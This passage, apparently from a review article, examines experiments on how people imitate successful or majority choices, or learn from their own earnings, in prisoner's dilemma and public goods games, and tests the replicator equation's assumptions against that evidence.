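| Earnings shown | 18% | 29% | 44% | 60% |

The response is about 2.4 times as steep when players can see the earnings, which is good evidence that some of them use that information. But about two fifths of the response remains when the earnings are hidden. Without the hidden-earnings groups, the whole response would have looked like players copying the successful.

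Grujić and Lenaerts point out that a player who sees a neighbour earning far more may switch actions out of anger rather than a wish to copy the neighbour. In a game with two actions, both motives lead to the same switch. The regression also treats all 7,200 choices as independent, although each person made 50 of them and people in a group influenced one another, so the real uncertainty is larger than the published figures.

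Cooperation fell from about 50 per cent to about 30 per cent within ten rounds, whether earnings were shown or hidden. The distributions of cooperation across players did not differ significantly between the two treatments, but in a regression on individual choices, estimated cooperation halfway through the game was 33 per cent with earnings shown and 40 per cent with earnings hidden. If the difference is real, seeing who is successful makes people somewhat less cooperative.

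### Successful players or common choices

Van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015), in *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, tested that effect by sorting people by the information they look for. In the first part, 200 people played several games in groups of five. Before each choice, they could buy up to four pieces of information about their groupmates, each a previous choice or a previous payoff. Nearly all requests were for either the choices of all four groupmates or the choices and payoffs of two.

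Most of the 145 people who requested information in all three social games kept to one type, with 69 always leaning towards what the majority did and 23 always leaning towards success. A month later, 160 of the participants returned to play again, most of them in groups of their own type. In a game where cooperating cost the player and benefited everyone else, the eight success-focused groups cooperated significantly less than the 16 majority-focused groups, and so earned less.

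In the first round, before anyone had seen what others did, success-focused players were about as likely to cooperate as majority-focused players (35 against 36 per cent). Van den Berg and colleagues did not assign the types at random, so the groups could still have differed in something that mattered only later. But when the researchers simulated groups with simplified versions of the observed responses, the difference in cooperation appeared again.

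When players saw other people's payoffs, they switched more often the better the opposite choice had done, and cooperators and defectors were equally sensitive to this. This is the closest match to the Fermi rule in any of these experiments. When players saw only other people's choices, cooperators were more likely to keep cooperating if more of their groupmates had cooperated, while defectors switched to cooperation in about 35 per cent of cases whatever the others had done.

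The mixture of types may also vary between countries. *Societal background influences social learning in cooperative decision making* reports that Chinese participants tended to copy behaviour that earned others more, while British participants tended to cooperate if enough others did. *Social learning strategies and cooperative behaviour* reports an online experiment where payoff-based copying explained contributions better than copying prestigious people or the majority. Its simulations suggest, however, that the level of cooperation depended more on people's general inclination to cooperate than on copying.

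### Competitors or players in the same position elsewhere

A copying rule also has to specify whose payoffs count. Jose Apesteguia, Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler studied this in a 2007 experiment where participants acted as firms choosing how much to produce. According to Grujić and Lenaerts's summary, people imitated when they knew the earnings of their competitors rather than those of players they did not compete with, and they imitated more when the difference in earnings was larger.

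The outcome can depend on whom firms copy. Suppose three firms each produce 3 units at no cost, and the price is 12 minus total output. The price is 3, and each firm earns 9. If one firm raises its output to 4, the price falls to 2, and that firm earns 8 while its competitors earn 6. Competitors who copy whoever did better in their own market will also produce 4, and then the price is zero and nobody earns anything. If the first firm had instead looked at a firm in another market where everyone still produced 3, it would have seen earnings of 9 and gone back to 3.

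Both comparisons use the same rule, "copy someone who earned more", but lead to opposite results. The same thing happens in public goods games when players copy only within their own group.

The finding is some evidence against role-dependent imitation. In a trust game between one investor and one trustee, an investor who copies other investors is learning from people in the same position in other games, and people in the market experiment imitated less when they saw that kind of comparison. The competing firms all had the same options, but investors and trustees have different ones, so the finding does not show that investors copy trustees. A direct test would show investors what other investors and trustees had earned, in a game that let them change roles.

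### Players who respond to choices and moods

Grujić and colleagues proposed that a player's chance of cooperating in the Madrid experiment depended on the player's own last choice and on how many neighbours had just cooperated, but not on other players' earnings. Players who had cooperated were more likely to do so again if more neighbours had cooperated, and the probability was above one half if at least three of the eight had. Players who had defected seldom cooperated next, and were slightly less likely to do so if many neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues called this moody conditional cooperation.

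In the last part of the experiment, 91 of the 169 players were moody conditional cooperators, 33 always defected, 36 mostly defected, 6 always cooperated and 3 mostly cooperated. A simulation with these proportions settled at 23 per cent cooperation, close to the observed 20 per cent, and reproduced the spread of earnings. When the researchers simulated "imitate the best" on the same lattice, cooperation ended either at zero or close to 100 per cent.

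In the last part, the types earned about the same, so a player who copied someone of another type would have gained nothing on average. This removes much of the pressure that the replicator equation relies on.

Moody conditional cooperation also suggests a different explanation for exploration. A defector who starts to cooperate among defectors may be trying to restart cooperation, and a cooperator who defects among cooperators may be exploiting them. A model that treats both changes as random will match how often they happen but misrepresent the reasons for them.

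The same pattern appeared in the German and Brussels data. In Brussels, a player who had cooperated in the previous round was 35 percentage points more likely to cooperate than one who had defected, whereas each additional cooperating neighbour added less than 3 points. The pattern appeared whether or not players could see earnings, so it cannot depend on copying successful players. Grujić and Lenaerts reply that it does not rule out copying, because copying would produce such similar choices that only a comparison between treatments can distinguish the two.

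Moody conditional cooperation describes people's behavior but doesn't explain how it develops. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) studies this by simulating players whose moody tendencies change under various learning rules. Of these rules, only reinforcement learning reproduced all of the experimental outcomes.

### Learning from one's own earnings

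In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) varied what players learned after each round of a public goods game. In Lausanne, 616 people played nine rounds in groups of four. Each unit a player contributed returned 0.4 units to every member of the group, so the contributor lost 0.6 units. Players never saw what the others earned.

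| What players saw after each round | Groups | Fall in contributions per round (percentage points) | Groups with a significant downward trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | 1.0 | 24% |
| Groupmates' contributions | 53 | 1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | 3.4 | 65% |

Contributions fell from 49 to 18 per cent among players who saw only their own earnings, and from 47 to 29 per cent among those who saw only their groupmates' contributions. The players whose contributions fell most could not have copied anyone, because they did not know what anyone else had done. Seeing others' contributions did not make the decline significantly faster than not seeing them.

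Burton-Chellew and Guérin conclude that most players start out confused and learn from their earnings that contributing does not pay. The opposing view is that people want to contribute if others do, and stop when others contribute less than they had hoped. In support of this view, when people choose in advance how much to contribute for each possible group average, many contribute more when others do. But Burton-Chellew and Guérin point out that people treat computers in a similar way. Before the main game, every participant played one round with three computers that chose at random, so a contribution could not help anyone. Even so, 82 per cent contributed something, and the average contribution was 41 per cent of their money. When asked whether a player who wanted to earn the most in a single round should take the others' contributions into account, only a quarter correctly answered no.

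Defenders of conditional cooperation can reply that some people may feel an urge to help even a computer. Burton-Chellew and West (2022), in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, describe a design that avoids this objection. Players put coins into a "black box" that returns an uncertain amount, without knowing that they are playing a public goods game with one another. In the original experiment, contributions started at 40 to 50 per cent and fell to about 15 per cent by the sixteenth round, much as they did when players knew the game they were playing.

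The new version replaced the hidden people with computers that chose at random, and the results were similar. When each coin returned 0.4 to everyone in a group of three, players ended up putting in about 3 to 5 of their 20 coins. With a return of 0.8, or in groups of 12, they still put in about 10 coins after 16 rounds, and between 5 and 6 after 40. In a comparison of 237 published public goods games, contributions also fell more slowly in large groups and when the return was high. Burton-Chellew and West attribute this to the weaker link between what players put in and what they get back.

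That pattern cannot by itself rule out copying, because copying predicts the same slow declines. Under proportional imitation, the rate of decline is the cost of contributing divided by the range of possible payoffs. This gives 0.43 per round for the group of three with a return of 0.4, 0.11 with a return of 0.8, and 0.12 for the group of 12. The black box shows that people's own earnings are enough to produce the decline, but not how much people would copy if they could see one another's success. Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment has the same limit, because it never showed participants their groupmates' earnings.

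The participants' stated motives are consistent with both views. When asked afterwards, 60 per cent said they had mainly wanted to earn money for themselves or to earn more than others, and 40 per cent said they had wanted equal outcomes or the best result for the group.

### A model that combines copying and trial and error

People may well both copy others and experiment for themselves. Hou, She and colleagues (2025), in *Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration*, model players on a network who do both. An experimenting player tries a new strategy for several time steps and keeps it only if it earned more than the old one. Meanwhile, the player's neighbours continue to copy others. If they copy a player who has started to cooperate, that player then has more cooperating neighbours and may earn more by cooperating. Players who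 judge an experiment by its later results are therefore more likely to keep cooperating than those who judge it by the first round.

In the model, a cooperator whose neighbours cooperate has reason to continue, whether learning by copying or from experience. Copying gives a defector with cooperating neighbours a reason to cooperate, but experience gives it a reason to keep defecting, because defecting has gone well. This matches moody conditional cooperation. The model also agrees with an experiment by Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel, in which people's own payoffs influenced their choices more than their neighbours' payoffs did.

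Hou and colleagues compared their model with published findings without running an experiment, and they matched general features rather than exact numbers. One of the contrasts they set out to explain is less puzzling than they suggest. The network helped cooperators in an experiment by David Rand and colleagues but not in Traulsen's, and Hou and colleagues describe both as having a ratio of benefit to cost above the number of neighbours. In Traulsen's experiment, however, the ratio was 0.30/0.10 = 3 and everybody had four neighbours, so by the usual network condition cooperators should not have done well. The Brussels experiment is a better test because its ratio was 5, and cooperation still stayed well below the 45 to 60 per cent that Grujić and Lenaerts expected.

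### The model's assumptions against the evidence

The experiments support some of the assumptions behind the replicator equation much better than others.

| Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Players switch more often when others earn much more | Supported, if players can see others' earnings. Part of the response remains when they can't. |
| Players only take up strategies that they see others use | Contradicted. About a quarter of players with nobody to copy switched anyway. |
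| Everybody follows the same rule | Contradicted. Some people look at success, others at the majority, and some never change. |
| A player's own history does not matter | Contradicted. The previous choice predicts the next one better than the neighbours' choices do. |
| Who meets whom can be treated as random | A fair approximation in these experiments, where fixed neighbours changed little. |
| Players copy only within their own role | Largely untested. |

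The assumption that matters most for extinction is that players never adopt a strategy that nobody is using. The next table compares cooperation late in three experiments with the equation's predictions under proportional imitation, assuming everyone reconsiders their strategy once per round and meets others at random. The last column adds unbiased exploration at a rate of 10 to 25 per cent per round.

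| Experiment | Cooperation at the start | Observed late in the game | Predicted from copying alone | Predicted with exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues, 25 rounds | 70% | below 30% | 0.6% | 26–38% |
| Grujić and colleagues, Madrid, 47 rounds | above 50% | about 20% | about 8% | 37–44% |
| Grujić and Lenaerts, 50 rounds | 50% | 30–40% | 0.03% | 32–42% |

The predicted decline in cooperation is slower for the Madrid experiment because cooperators and defectors both earned nothing against a defector, so the advantage of defecting shrank as cooperators became rare.

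In all three cases, a model with copying alone correctly predicts the direction of change but not the level of cooperation. Adding exploration brings the predictions much closer, except in Madrid, where the model predicts about twice as much cooperation as was observed. A large minority of the Madrid players always or mostly defected, which a model with uniform exploration leaves out. Agreement in the other two cases doesn't prove that the remaining cooperation is random, because moody conditional cooperators, or confused players who have not finished learning, could produce the same level. The black box games were still moving towards zero after 40 rounds, so an experiment of 25 or 50 rounds may also be too short to distinguish a permanent level of cooperation from a slow decline.
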